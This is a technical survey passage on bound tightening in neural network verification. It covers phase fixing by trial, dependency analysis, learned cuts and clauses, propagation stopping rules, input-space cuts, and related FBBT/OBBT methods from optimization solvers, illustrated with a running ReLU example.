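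In 105 of 108 runs, the CROWN-based method could not exclude any part of the input region, and it never found an inner region. BernBRS's inner regions covered on average 2% to 85% of the true set, depending on the network, and the results were generally worst for the widest networks. The experiments do not separate the effect of the backward passes from that of BernBRS's splitting strategy, which can also split on the neurons' ranges. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with INVPROP, whose published version does not support Bernstein activations.

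## Fixing phases by trial and by dependencies between neurons

The methods so far fix a ReLU only when its own bounds lie on one side of zero. But a phase can be impossible even when the bounds allow both. In the running query, y ≥ 0.5, the row and ReLU rules leave a with bounds [−2, 2], yet assuming a is inactive soon leads to a contradiction. A solver can rule out such a phase by assuming it and checking what follows, or by working out how one neuron's phase restricts another's.

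### Iterative propagation

Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues (2020), in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks*, turned the first idea into a preprocessing step for Marabou:

1. Take an unfixed ReLU and assume the phase with the smaller range.
2. Run the solver on the query with this assumption, under a short time limit.
3. If the answer is UNSAT, no solution has that phase, so add the other phase to the query permanently. If time runs out, leave the ReLU unfixed.
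4. After trying every unfixed ReLU, start again if at least one trial succeeded. Otherwise stop.

Repeating the round can help because each fixed phase makes the remaining trials easier. A SAT answer in step 2 would settle the whole query, but the algorithm ignores this case because it occurs in practice only on very easy queries.

In the running example, the first trial assumes that a is inactive. The row and ReLU rules refute this, so a is active. The second trial assumes that b is inactive and is refuted in the same way, so b is active. Every phase is now fixed, and the combined row c = x1 − 1 + r + s − t gives c ≤ 0, which contradicts the query. The two trials and this final check are the same three problems as the leaves of a search with two splits, so they take as much work. In a larger network the trials can save work, because a phase fixed before the search holds in every branch.

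The choice in step 1 is meant to make the trial return UNSAT quickly. Suppose a ReLU's input lies in [−1, 9]. If we assume the ReLU is inactive, this range shrinks to [−1, 0] and the output becomes 0, which tightens many later bounds, whereas assuming it is active only shrinks the range to [0, 9]. Wu and colleagues measure this imbalance by the ReLU's polarity, (u + l)/(u − l), which is 0.8 here and 0 for a range centred on zero. A ReLU with polarity near 1 or −1 is a poor choice to split on, because one of the two subproblems is nearly as hard as the original. It is a good candidate for a trial, which may fix its phase before the search has to split on it.

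When the search does split, their direction heuristic instead explores the phase with the larger range first, because that phase is more likely to contain a solution.

Phases fixed by trial hold for solutions of the query, not for the whole input region, so the solver has to discard them when the output constraint changes, as with backward bounds.

### What the trials gained in 2020

The 2020 experiments used 680 queries about ACAS Xu, an aircraft taxiing system and MNIST classifiers. Each query had eight cores and one hour, and each trial had 2 seconds. The base strategy split the input region for ACAS Xu and split on ReLUs for the other networks. These are the numbers of queries solved:

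| Strategy | SAT | UNSAT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 101 | 458 | 559 |
| Base + iterative propagation | 99 | 463 | 562 |
| Base + direction heuristics | 105 | 461 | 566 |
| Base + both | 109 | 465 | 574 |

Iterative propagation therefore added three solved queries on its own and eight alongside the direction heuristics, or about 1% of the total. The two SAT queries it lost were on MNIST.

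The trials also slowed down easy queries. With the direction heuristics in use, the version with trials had solved fewer queries than the version without them for the first 500 seconds, and pulled ahead only after that. On the 45 SAT queries for ACAS Xu, adding the trials to the base strategy raised the average time from 109 to 187 seconds. This 78-second increase is about how long one full round takes if most trials time out, since 300 ReLUs at 2 seconds each take 75 seconds on eight cores.

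A second experiment varied the time limit per trial on 120 queries, each run on 32 cores. The number of fixed ReLUs kept rising with longer limits, but performance stopped improving beyond 8 seconds per ReLU.

These results may not hold for current versions of Marabou. In 2020 the solver used symbolic intervals only for networks with at most ten inputs, so on the image networks the trials may have fixed some ReLUs that DeepPoly would now fix in a single pass.

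### Trying both phases

A trial that ends without a contradiction can still be useful if the solver also tries the other phase. Any bound that holds in both cases holds overall. The solver can therefore take the smaller of a neuron's two lower bounds and the larger of its two upper bounds, which may fix its phase.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, use this rule in Marabou. Lookahead simulates splits on several candidate neurons to choose the best one, and these simulations produce the bounds as a by-product. They try ten candidates at each of the top five levels of the search, splitting on each candidate and then on a second neuron before propagating bounds.

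In the running example, DeepPoly still gives c ≤ 1 in both cases after a split on a alone. After a further split on b, the upper bound on c is 0 in all four cases, so c is inactive. This deduction does not use the output constraint, so it holds for every query on this input region.

Davis and colleagues measured the effect of phase fixing separately on two benchmarks. On NN4Sys, which contains networks used in computer systems, three versions of the solver each solved 80 of 120 queries. The version with an existing rule for choosing splits took 127 seconds on average. Lookahead without phase fixing increased the average to 148 seconds, and adding phase fixing reduced it to 115. On the other benchmark, lookahead increased the number of solved queries from 30 to 47, and phase fixing did not change this number.

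The team left phase fixing out of their α,β-CROWN version and called it unsound there, because CROWN's choice of slopes can loosen later bounds after a split. But a looser bound is still sound, and the solver can keep the earlier bound wherever it is tighter.

### Implications between phases

Each trial can take a full solver call, but a short calculation is enough to find some dependencies between neurons. *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues, 2020) defines two unfixed ReLUs as dependent if fixing the first in one of its phases also fixes the second.

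Suppose the example network has another neuron, q = x1 + x2 − 1, beside a = x1 + x2. The range of q is [−3, 1], so its own bounds do not fix its phase. But q = a − 1, so if q is active, a is at least 1 and therefore active too. Equivalently, if a is inactive, so is q. This implication excludes one of the pair's four phase combinations, the one with q active and a inactive. In a network with n unfixed ReLUs, one such implication rules out a quarter of the 2^n combinations.

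For two neurons m and n in the same layer, the test looks at each neuron's range where the other is exactly zero:

| n where m = 0 | m where n = 0 | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| negative | positive | n active, so m active |
| positive | negative | n inactive, so m inactive |
| negative | negative | n active, so m inactive |
| positive | positive | n inactive, so m active |

Setting a = 0 gives q = −1, and setting q = 0 gives a = 1. This matches the first row, with q as n and a as m.

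The test is valid for first-layer neurons because the possible pairs (a, q) form a convex set. If some input gave a negative a and a positive q, the straight line from that pair to (1, 0) would cross a = 0 at a positive q, which contradicts q being −1 there. For later layers, the test can use the box defined by the bounds on the previous layer's outputs, which is also convex.

The neurons a and b have no such implication. Where a = 0, b equals 2·x1 and can have either sign.

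A solver can miss the implication between a and q even after splitting on a. With a ≤ 0, the original row for q still gives q ≤ 1, and DeepPoly gives the same bound because it concretizes over the whole input square. The combined row q = a − 1 gives q ≤ −1, but it appears in the tableau only after a suitable pivot.

For neurons in neighbouring layers, the test uses only the existing interval bounds. If the first neuron is inactive, its output is 0, so the solver removes its contribution from the second neuron's bounds and checks the sign again. For example, the second-layer neuron g = b⁺ − q⁺ has bounds [−1, 2] when b⁺ lies in [0, 2] and q⁺ in [0, 1]. If q is inactive, g's lower bound rises to 0, so g is active.

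Assuming the first neuron is active does not help in this test, because its output can still be anywhere between 0 and its upper bound. Botoeva and colleagues skip pairs of neurons more than one layer apart because, by their analysis, the implications between neighbouring layers already exclude the same combinations of phases.

### Dependencies during the search

As the search fixes more neurons, the remaining bounds tighten and more implications hold. Venus, the verifier from Botoeva's team, therefore looks for implications during the search. It gives the query to Gurobi as a MILP and repeats the analysis at some of Gurobi's search nodes. At each of these nodes, it recomputes the bounds under the phases chosen so far, tests the pairs, and adds each implication it finds to the program as a linear inequality, or cut.

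A binary variable δ can represent each neuron's phase, with 1 meaning active. The implication "if q is active, then a is active" becomes δ_q ≤ δ_a. If it holds only when b is inactive, the cut is δ_q ≤ δ_a + δ_b. This cut can safely be added to the whole program because it excludes nothing when b is active (δ_b = 1).

They tested Venus on 100 images with an MNIST classifier that has two hidden layers of 512 neurons. The times are averages over the images that every version solved:

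| Version | Solved | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M encoding only | 98 | 38.2 |
| + implications between layers | 99 | 30.1 |
| + implications within layers | 98 | 33.0 |
| + both kinds | 98 | 25.8 |
| + tighter ReLU encoding, no implications | 100 | 36.0 |
| All methods | 100 | 26.5 |

The implications reduced the average time by about a third, but the tighter encoding solved the last two images. Each run of the analysis takes time proportional to the number of layers times the square of their width, so how often it runs affects the total time. Venus was fastest when it ran the analysis at about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities. The team turned it off for ACAS Xu, so these results don't show how it performs on small networks with few inputs.

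A verifier can also use implications to choose splits that leave subproblems with fewer binary variables. *Towards Scalable Complete Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Dependency-Based Branching* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2021) takes this approach and reports a 145% performance gain over the best complete verifiers of the time on the fully connected networks from the first verification competition.

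### Cuts from closed branches

Dependency analysis considers two neurons at a time. A closed branch gives an implication among any number of them, since it proves that no solution has that combination of phases. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn this into a cut. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. If a closed branch had the ReLUs in a set A active and those in a set I inactive, the cut is

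Σ δ over A − Σ δ over I ≤ |A| − 1,

where |A| is the number of ReLUs in A. Only the excluded combination violates it.

In the running example, the branch with both a and b active is infeasible, which gives the cut δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1. This cut can tighten bounds in branches where the solver has split on neither neuron. The big-M encoding has a⁺ ≤ 2δ_a and b⁺ ≤ 2δ_b, so a⁺ + b⁺ ≤ 2 and therefore c ≤ 2 − (x1 + 1) = 1 − x1. Since the query requires c ≥ 0.5, x1 is at most 0.5, whereas the relaxation without the cut excludes no inputs.

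However, the cut has no effect in the tree that produced it, because every other branch differs from the closed one in at least one phase and so already satisfies the cut. BICCOS addresses this problem in two ways.

The first is to shorten the cut. Suppose the search splits on q before a and b, and closes the branch where q is inactive and a and b are active. The cut is then δ_a + δ_b − δ_q ≤ 1, which has no effect where q is active. Suppose also that the contradiction didn't depend on the split on q. BICCOS drops the splits that seem to have contributed least to the bound and checks whether the remaining ones still close the branch. If they do, as in this example, it obtains δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1, which also restricts the half of the tree where q is active.

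BICCOS also grows several shallow search trees before the main search. A cut from one tree is valid in all of them, and because the trees split on different neurons, even a cut that BICCOS has not shortened can be useful in the others.

BICCOS also merges pairs of cuts. Adding δ_a + δ_b ≤ 1 and δ_a − δ_b ≤ 0 gives 2δ_a ≤ 1, and since δ_a must be 0 or 1, a is inactive. This last step does not hold in the LP relaxation, which allows fractional values. Even if cuts exclude all four combinations of phases for a and b, δ_a = δ_b = 1/2 satisfies all four cuts.

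A version with shortened cuts, but without multiple trees or cuts from a MILP solver, proved 125 of 200 queries on a CIFAR-100 benchmark, while β-CROWN proved 119. On TinyImageNet, it proved 140 and β-CROWN proved 135. The networks in these benchmarks have 14 to 32 million parameters, too many for the MILP solver that an earlier method used to find cuts.

The effect on the size of the search varied between networks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of subproblems visited fell from about 63,800 to 18,600. On another it rose from about 1,600 to 26,600, although the share of images proved robust also rose, from 51% to 55%. If each average covers the queries that version solved, the number may have risen because the newly solved queries were harder. Zhou and colleagues report that, for a hard query, shortening cuts takes 3 to 20 seconds in total and the extra trees take 2 to 10 seconds.

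### Learned clauses in Marabou

Recent work on Marabou records closed branches as clauses instead of linear cuts. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The closed branch with a and b active gives the clause "a inactive or b inactive". A SAT solver, a program that checks whether Boolean formulas can be satisfied, then applies unit propagation to the clauses. When all but one of a clause's alternatives are false, it infers that the last one is true.

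Suppose the solver also has the clause "q inactive or a active", which expresses the dependency above. If the search makes q active, this clause makes a active, and the first clause then makes b inactive, so the solver fixes both phases without computing any bounds. These phases tighten the linear problem, where c = x2 − 1 then contradicts c ≥ 0.5, and the solver closes the branch.

For each closed branch, Elsaleh and colleagues store a clause that rules out the full combination of phase choices that led to it. Like an unshortened cut, this clause cannot help in the tree that produced it, so they use it for later queries on the same network. It remains valid if the new query's input region and set of bad outputs both lie within the old ones. For example, a clause learned for a perturbation of size ε holds for any smaller perturbation of the same image, but not necessarily for a larger one.

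Only a few of these clauses lead to a deduction. In a search for the largest safe perturbation of MNIST images, Marabou recorded an average of 107 clauses per image, and these closed a branch or fixed a phase an average of 8.2 times. But the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, because one deduction near the top of a search tree can remove a large part of it.

Shorter clauses apply in more branches. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, obtain them from the proof that closes a branch, by adapting the analysis that Isac and colleagues developed for removing unnecessary lemmas. For each bound that the proof's weighted sum relies on, the analysis asks where it came from:

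- A bound from the query adds nothing to the clause.
- A bound from a case split adds the opposite phase.
- A bound from a ReLU lemma leads to the lemma's own proof, which the analysis examines in the same way.

In the branch with q inactive and a and b active, the combined row for c uses x1 ≤ 1, r ≤ 0, s ≤ 0 and t ≥ 0. Only r ≤ 0 and s ≤ 0 come from splits, on a and b, so the clause is "a inactive or b inactive". BICCOS had to solve the branch again to find that q was unnecessary, while PICID can determine this from the proof.

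PICID uses the same analysis when bounds fix a phase during the search. If the SAT solver requests a reason, PICID traces the bound back to the splits it depends on and returns an implication, such as "a is active or q is inactive".

On 540 MNIST queries, PICID proved 209 UNSAT, while the proof-producing version of Marabou that it extends proved 165. PICID found fewer counterexamples, 25 compared with Marabou's 35. PICID also chooses its splits differently, so the extra proofs may not all come from the clauses.

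## When tightening stops and how often to run it

One new bound can lead to others. Raising a neuron's lower bound to 0 fixes its ReLU as active, which can tighten bounds in the next layer, and a row that contains one of those neurons may then tighten the bounds of a neuron in an earlier layer. A solver therefore applies its rules in rounds. On some problems the rounds can keep improving bounds forever, so the solver needs a rule for when to stop and a schedule for when to start again.

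### Endless and slow propagation

Suppose a network has one input v in [0, 1] and one output u = v/2, and the query asks whether the output can equal the input. The only solution is u = v = 0. The row rules approach it without ever reaching it:

1. u = v/2 gives u ≤ 1/2.
2. u = v then gives v ≤ 1/2.
3. u = v/2 now gives u ≤ 1/4, and so on.

Each pass through the two equations halves both upper bounds. This never ends in exact arithmetic, but in double-precision floating point it ends after 1,075 passes, when half of the smallest positive number rounds to 0. An LP that maximizes v subject to both equations returns 0 at once, because subtracting one equation from the other leaves v/2 = 0.

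Propagation can also take many rounds to finish. In the running example, the row and ReLU rules took a few rounds to refute c ≥ 0.5 in the branch where a is inactive. Suppose the query required only c ≥ δ, for some small δ > 0. In this branch c = b⁺ − p⁺, so b⁺ is at least δ and the first round fixes b as active. After that, the upper bound on x1 limits b⁺, which limits p⁺ to a value smaller by δ, which limits x1 again. Each round lowers the upper bound on x1 by δ, and a similar chain raises its lower bound by δ. The bounds start at 1 and −1, so they cross after slightly more than 1/δ rounds, which is 3 rounds for δ = 0.5 and 1,001 for δ = 0.001. But once b is active, c equals −x2 − 1, and DeepPoly or an LP can refute the query immediately for any δ.

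### Where the loops come from

Interval propagation from the inputs has no such loops. In a layered network, a neuron's interval depends only on intervals in earlier layers, so a single pass from inputs to outputs gives every interval its final value. Solving the equations backwards at this stage doesn't tighten any of them. For example, p⁺ already has the range [0, 2], but p⁺ = a⁺ + b⁺ − c gives it the wider range [−4, 6], because the interval [−2, 4] for c came from the same row.

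An output constraint changes this because it adds a bound that did not come from the inputs. The rules propagate it back to earlier neurons, whose new bounds then affect later neurons again. Without the constraint u = v, the small example above would need only one pass. A case split has a similar effect, but it adds its bound in the middle of the network. Combined tableau rows can start a loop even without an output constraint or a split, since they may tighten a neuron beyond what its sources imply.

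Propagation over linear constraints can go on forever only if the graph that links each variable to its constraints contains a cycle. Few neural networks lack such a cycle. The inputs x1 and x2 both appear in the rows for a and b, which is enough to form one.

### The limit of propagation

*On feasibility based bounds tightening* (Belotti, Cafieri et al., 2012) analyses this process for optimization problems in general. It treats a round as a function that takes a box (a lower and an upper bound for every variable) and returns another box. The function never enlarges a box, and if one box lies inside another, its result lies inside the other's result. A standard fixed-point theorem then shows that the rounds converge to a unique limit, the largest box that another round would leave unchanged. The order in which the solver applies the rules affects how quickly it approaches the limit, but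 not the limit itself.

If all the constraints are linear and the limit is not empty, a single LP can compute it in polynomial time, even when propagation would never reach it. The LP's variables are the bounds themselves, its constraints require that no rule can tighten the box further, and its objective is to maximize the box's total width. In the example, let U and V be the upper bounds on u and v. The rules require U ≤ V/2 and V ≤ U. Together these give V ≤ V/2, so V must be 0.

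The limit can be looser than the tightest bounds the constraints imply. Suppose x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, with both variables in [−1, 1]. The only solution is x1 = x2 = 0, but no rule improves any bound, so the limit is the starting box. LP tightening finds this solution because it uses both equations together, but it requires solving two LPs per variable.

Belotti and colleagues also prove that propagation never finishes in a finite number of rounds if its limit reduces some variable's interval from positive width to a single value. The theorem assumes smooth functions and a solution strictly inside the starting box. The example with u and v fails the second assumption because its solution lies on the edge of [0, 1], but the theorem would apply if both ranges were [−1, 1]. ReLUs are not smooth, and they can reduce an interval to a point in one step, because a⁺ is exactly 0 once the bounds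 show that a ≤ 0.

Propagation over bounded integer ranges always ends, because each improvement is at least 1, but it may take exponentially long. Bordeaux, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) show that computing the final bounds is NP-complete, even if every constraint is a linear inequality in two variables. The phase variables in a MILP encoding do not cause such long runs by themselves, since tightening a 0–1 variable once fixes its value.

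Belotti, Cafieri and colleagues measured how much slow convergence matters in practice in *Feasibility-based bounds tightening via fixed points*, an earlier version of the work. On 172 problems from a public library, propagation with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ took 394 seconds in total, while the LP took 9 seconds, not counting the time to construct it. However, propagation was faster on 43% of the problems, and one large problem that needed only two rounds accounted for 218 of the 394 seconds. Only three problems showed clear signs of not converging, with 15, 29 and 321 rounds, and together they took 80 seconds. Slow convergence was therefore rare in this collection, and most of the propagation time was spent on a few rounds on very large problems.

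### Stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop when a pass improves the bounds by less than some tolerance. Propagation then always ends, but it can take many passes. If the network in the example computed u = 0.999v instead of u = v/2, each pass would lower the upper bounds by only 0.1%. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would allow about 6,900 passes, while a tolerance of 0.01 would stop after the first pass with both bounds at 0.999, far from the limit of 0.

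Belotti and colleagues point out that a small gain can also come just before a large one, and ReLUs make this likely. Suppose a has the bounds [−0.001, 2]. The row for the auxiliary variable r = a⁺ − a then gives r ≤ 2.001. Raising the lower bound on a by 0.001 makes the ReLU active, and the upper bound on r falls to 0. A solver that ignored the first improvement because it was too small would also miss the second.

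A cap on the number of rounds limits the time spent tightening, regardless of progress. Shmuel and Katz allow PMNR ten rounds, though in their test it solved almost as many queries in less time with a single round. A cap is easy to set for a method with slow rounds, because the first round often brings most of the benefit.

Solvers can also stop when a round fixes no new phase. Wu and colleagues use this rule in forward-backward analysis and usually stop within six rounds. They note that their analysis may never reach a fixed point. The uniqueness result above does not carry over to analyses based on DeepPoly. No round makes the bounds worse, but tighter bounds can make DeepPoly choose a different slope and produce a looser result later on, so the order of the steps may affect the final bounds.

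In the slow branch of the running example, the first round fixes b and the second fixes nothing, so the rule stops the solver. This saves 999 rounds when δ = 0.001, but when δ = 0.5 the solver stops one round before the contradiction. Stopping does little harm in either case if DeepPoly runs next, since it can close the branch now that b is fixed. In other cases the rule may stop too early, because narrower bounds also shrink the triangles of unfixed ReLUs, which can make the relaxation infeasible even when no new phase is fixed.

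The README in the *Marabou* repository gives no tolerance or round limit for deciding when bounds are saturated.

### Schedules in Reluplex and Marabou

After every pivot, Reluplex tightens only the entering variable, which has just become basic. This variable now has its own row in the tableau, so the row rules may yield a tighter bound for it. Every few thousand pivots, Reluplex tightens bounds using all the equations in the tableau.

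The full passes add little work on average. With about 305 rows, as in an ACAS Xu network, a full pass every 3,000 pivots would mean examining about a tenth of a row more per pivot. But a pivot also changes other rows, which Reluplex does not check until the next full pass. A combined row with a useful cancellation, like the one that expresses c through x1, r, s and t, could appear and disappear before then.

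During preprocessing, Marabou 2.0 repeatedly propagates bounds over all constraints, which can turn ReLUs into linear equations before the search begins. Version 1 did this too, but the step could become a bottleneck. According to Wu and colleagues, a better data structure made this preprocessing step about 60 times faster. During the search, Marabou 2.0 schedules its network-level analysis by search states instead of pivots.

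The methods from the previous sections follow quite different schedules:

| Method | When it runs |
|---|---|
| Reluplex, entering variable | After every pivot |
| Reluplex, whole tableau | Every few thousand pivots |
| Marabou 2.0, propagation over all constraints | In preprocessing |
| Marabou 2.0, DeepPoly | At each new search state |
| PMNR | Before the first split |
| Lookahead | At the top five levels of the search |
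| Venus, dependency analysis | At about one in 4,000 to 7,000 opportunities |

Solvers mostly run slower methods near the root, where a bound computed once holds for the whole tree. But the relaxation is loosest there because fewer phases are fixed. In the running example, LPs with the output constraint fix no ReLU at the root, so running them only there would not help. After one split on a, they close both branches.

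Belotti and colleagues compared three schedules in Couenne, a solver for nonlinear optimization problems that can include integer variables. One schedule used up to five rounds of propagation at every search node. Another replaced propagation with the LP that computes its limit. The third used up to three rounds at every node and added the LP at every fifth node, provided that the LP had helped at the root. These are total times in seconds for the 415 problems that all three solved within two hours each:

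| Schedule | Nonlinear problems | Linear integer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation at every node | 55,079 | 17,016 |
| LP at every node | 36,888 | 13,186 |
| Propagation, with an LP at every fifth node | 19,288 | 25,592 |

The mixed schedule was by far the fastest on the nonlinear problems and the slowest on the linear integer ones. A ReLU network encoded as a MILP belongs to the linear integer group, although the test set contained general optimization problems rather than networks. Totals like these also depend heavily on a few hard problems. Even so, the difference between the two groups suggests that verifier developers should test schedules on their own queries instead of copying one from another field.

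### Keeping and restoring bounds

A case split only adds constraints, so every bound that held before the split also holds in both branches. The solver can keep these bounds and apply only the rules that involve bounds the split changed, then the rules that involve any bounds changed as a result. After a split on a, for example, it can start with the rows that contain a, a⁺ or r.

Bounds derived after a split hold only in that branch, so the solver has to remove them when it backtracks. Marabou 2.0 stores bounds and phases in context-dependent data structures, an idea from the constraint solver CVC4. Each structure has a level that rises with every split. When the search backtracks, the level falls and the structure automatically restores the values it had at that level.

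Bounds also stay valid when a solver splits the input region, because each part lies inside the original region. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse learned clauses across such splits for the same reason.

### Keeping bounds while cutting the input region

Splitting the input region, like propagation, can bring a bound ever closer to a limit without reaching it. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives an example. The network computes max(x, y) as x + ReLU(y − x), both inputs lie in [0, 1], and the aim is to prove that the output is at most 1. The ReLU changes phase along the diagonal y = x. A verifier like ReluVal halves the range of one input at a time, and some part always contains a piece of the diagonal. If it halves x's range n times, keeping the part next to 1, the symbolic upper bound on the output there is 1 + 1/(2^n + 1). This is 1.5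 at the start and about 1.001 after ten halvings, but it never reaches 1.

Their tool, DCut, cuts along the diagonal instead. Bound propagation needs a box as its input region, so DCut introduces new coordinates proportional to y − x and y + x. In the half where y ≥ x, propagation now shows that the ReLU is active. The bound on the output is still 1.5, because the box in the new coordinates contains points outside the original square. DCut then returns to the original coordinates but keeps the ReLU's phase. The output simplifies to x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. In the other half the ReLU is inactive and the output is x, so one cut completes the proof.

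This works only because DCut keeps the tight input bounds from the old coordinates when it moves to the new ones, which fix the phase. DCut can also use a split on *a* to shrink the input square, which DeepPoly, as described earlier, cannot do.

For a neuron in a deeper layer, DCut has only a lower and an upper linear expression in the inputs, and these may differ. It then creates up to three subproblems:

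- The lower expression is at least 0, so the ReLU is active.
- The upper expression is at most 0, so the ReLU is inactive.
- The lower expression is at most 0 and the upper one at least 0, so the ReLU may stay unfixed.

DCut uses LPs to check whether each subproblem contains any inputs and to find its bounds in the new coordinates. These LPs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, not the network's neurons, so for ACAS Xu they have five variables. Every subproblem lies inside the region it came from, so all earlier neuron bounds remain valid.

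Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases, often by a wide margin. In one case it verified 17,532 subproblems while ReluVal verified 621,592, and in another the numbers were 64 and 33,000. But the average depth of DCut's verified subproblems was lower than ReluVal's in only 45.82% of cases.

Despite the smaller searches, DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, which Hjort and Rezine attribute to the LPs. The experiments also don't show how much of the reduction in search comes from keeping earlier bounds, because DCut also differs from ReluVal in where it cuts and how it relaxes ReLUs. It uses the tighter relaxation from Neurify, a later verifier, where ReluVal often falls back on constants. Hjort and Rezine don't report results for a version of DCut that discards its earlier bounds after every cut, which would have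 isolated the effect of keeping them.

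## The same techniques in constraint and integer programming

Bound tightening is much older than neural network verification. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (Puranik and Sahinidis, 2017) traces it to several fields, including mathematical programming, constraint programming, interval arithmetic and artificial intelligence. General-purpose solvers use most of the methods described so far, along with techniques that make the slower ones practical.

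### Domain propagation

In constraint programming, a variable's domain is the set of values it can still take. Domain propagation removes values that some constraint rules out. The domain of a continuous variable is usually an interval, so propagation can only raise its lower bound or reduce its upper bound, which is bound tightening.

A box is bounds consistent if no single constraint can tighten it. This means that when any variable is set to its lower or upper bound, each constraint containing it can be satisfied by some values of the other variables within their bounds. In the running example, interval propagation from the inputs gives such a box, even though its upper bound for c is 4 and the true maximum is 0.

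Constraint solvers often propagate until they reach a chosen level of consistency. Puranik and Sahinidis explain that global optimization solvers usually stop earlier, because they also get bounds from relaxations and their search converges without a consistency guarantee.

For a linear inequality k₁v₁ + … + kₙvₙ ≤ d, propagation uses the smallest value, or minimum activity, that the other terms can reach. To bound v_h, let m be the sum of min(kⱼ·l(vⱼ), kⱼ·u(vⱼ)) over all j except h. Then:

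- if k_h > 0, v_h ≤ (d − m)/k_h
- if k_h < 0, v_h ≥ (d − m)/k_h

Puranik and Sahinidis give an example with v₁ + v₂ ≥ 4 and v₂ + v₃ ≤ 1, where v₁ is in [−2, 4], v₂ in [0, 4] and v₃ in [−1, 1]. The first inequality gives v₁ ≥ 0 and the second gives v₂ ≤ 2. With v₂ ≤ 2, the first inequality now gives v₁ ≥ 2.

This is the tableau-row rule in another form. The row v = Σ kⱼwⱼ is equivalent to two inequalities, v − Σ kⱼwⱼ ≤ 0 and Σ kⱼwⱼ − v ≤ 0. In the first inequality, the minimum activity of the other terms is minus the largest possible value of Σ kⱼwⱼ, so the formula bounds v from above by that largest value, as Reluplex's deriveUpperBound does. The second inequality gives deriveLowerBound in the same way.

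SMT solvers also use the row rule. They decide formulas that combine Boolean logic with constraints such as linear inequalities. A SAT solver chooses which inequalities should hold, and an arithmetic solver checks whether they can hold together. *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)* (Dutertre and de Moura, 2006) presents a simplex solver that backtracks quickly and passes deductions to the SAT solver. In bound refinement, the simplex solver derives a bound from a row and checks whether it decides any inequality in the formula. For example, if a row gives a ≥ 1, the inequality a ≥ 0 must be true, so the SAT solver doesn't have to try the opposite. When that inequality represents a ReLU's phase, bound refinement fixes the phase.

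### One constraint or all of them

General solvers use two kinds of bound tightening. Feasibility-based bound tightening (FBBT) propagates one constraint at a time. Optimization-based bound tightening (OBBT) minimizes and maximizes each variable over a relaxation of the whole problem, which usually takes two LPs per variable.

*Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with SCIP 8* (Bestuzheva, Chmiela and colleagues, 2023) describes how both work in SCIP, an open-source solver for problems with integer variables and nonlinear constraints. SCIP's FBBT evaluates each constraint with interval arithmetic to check whether it can hold, then works backward through the operations to tighten the variables' bounds. For example, it can derive v ≤ 0 from exp(v) ≤ 1.

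Puranik and Sahinidis give an example where OBBT tightens bounds and FBBT does not. Let v₁ and v₂ both lie in [−3, 5], with 0 ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 4 and −2 ≤ v₂ − v₁ ≤ 2. FBBT uses one constraint at a time, and v₁ + v₂ ≤ 4 alone gives only v₁ ≤ 7. But adding v₁ + v₂ ≤ 4 and v₁ − v₂ ≤ 2 gives v₁ ≤ 3, and solving the LPs tightens the bounds on both variables to [−1, 3]. The row rule is a special case of OBBT, because it gives the optimum of an LP with only one constraint. LP tightening in a verifier is OBBT applied layer by layer to pre-activation values.

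Once an optimization solver that is minimizing has found a solution with objective value U, it needs only better ones, so it can add an objective cutoff, a constraint that the objective be at most U. Suppose a solver is minimizing c in the running example and has found an input with c = −0.75. The cutoff c ≤ −0.75 then reduces the ranges of x1 and x2 to [−0.25, 0.25], as it did when it was the output constraint of a query. If the solver next finds an input with c = −0.9, the ranges shrink to [−0.1, 0.1]. A verifier's output constraint, by contrast, keeps the same threshold throughout the search.

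### Fewer and cheaper LPs

OBBT on n variables requires up to 2n LPs, many of which don't tighten any bound. Solvers can often identify these in advance by filtering. *Using two-dimensional Projections for Stronger Separation and Propagation of Bilinear Terms* (2019) explains that if any feasible point of the relaxation has a variable at its current bound, no LP over that relaxation can tighten that bound.

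In the running example, the relaxation contains the corner (1, 1) with a⁺ = 2 and b⁺ = 1. At this point x1, x2, a, p and c all equal their DeepPoly upper bounds, so the five maximizations for these variables are unnecessary.

Filtering skips only LPs that cannot improve a bound, whereas Marabou's sampling skips LPs that cannot fix a phase. For c, sampling skipped the minimization, which would have tightened the lower bound, and kept the maximization, which changes nothing. Filtering keeps the minimization and skips the maximization.

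According to Weltge in *prop_obbt.h*, SCIP looks for useful points in three places. It first checks the solution of its latest LP relaxation. It then solves extra LPs that optimize a weighted sum of variables, to push several towards their bounds at once. Finally, it checks the solutions of the tightening LPs as it solves them. In the running example, maximizing x1 + x2 leads to the corner (1, 1), so a single LP settles the upper bounds of x1, x2, a and p.

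Solvers can get more out of warm starts by ordering the remaining LPs so that those with nearby solutions follow each other. SCIP orders them greedily by default (Weltge and Mueller, *prop_obbt.c*). *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) instead solves the LPs together, stacking their objectives into one matrix.

Solvers can also reuse an LP's dual solution, which gives a weight for each constraint. Adding up the weighted constraints produces an inequality of the form

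v ≤ Σ rⱼwⱼ + μU + constant,

where the wⱼ are other variables and μ ≥ 0 is the weight of the objective cutoff. This Lagrangian variable bound stays valid throughout the search. When a split tightens some wⱼ, or the solver finds a better solution and lowers U, substituting the new values may tighten v without another LP.

In the running example with cutoff c ≤ U, the LP that maximizes x1 uses the lower edges a⁺ ≥ a and b⁺ ≥ b, which give c ≥ x1 − 1 and therefore x1 ≤ 1 + U. When U drops from −0.75 to −0.9, a single addition updates the upper bound on x1 from 0.25 to 0.1.

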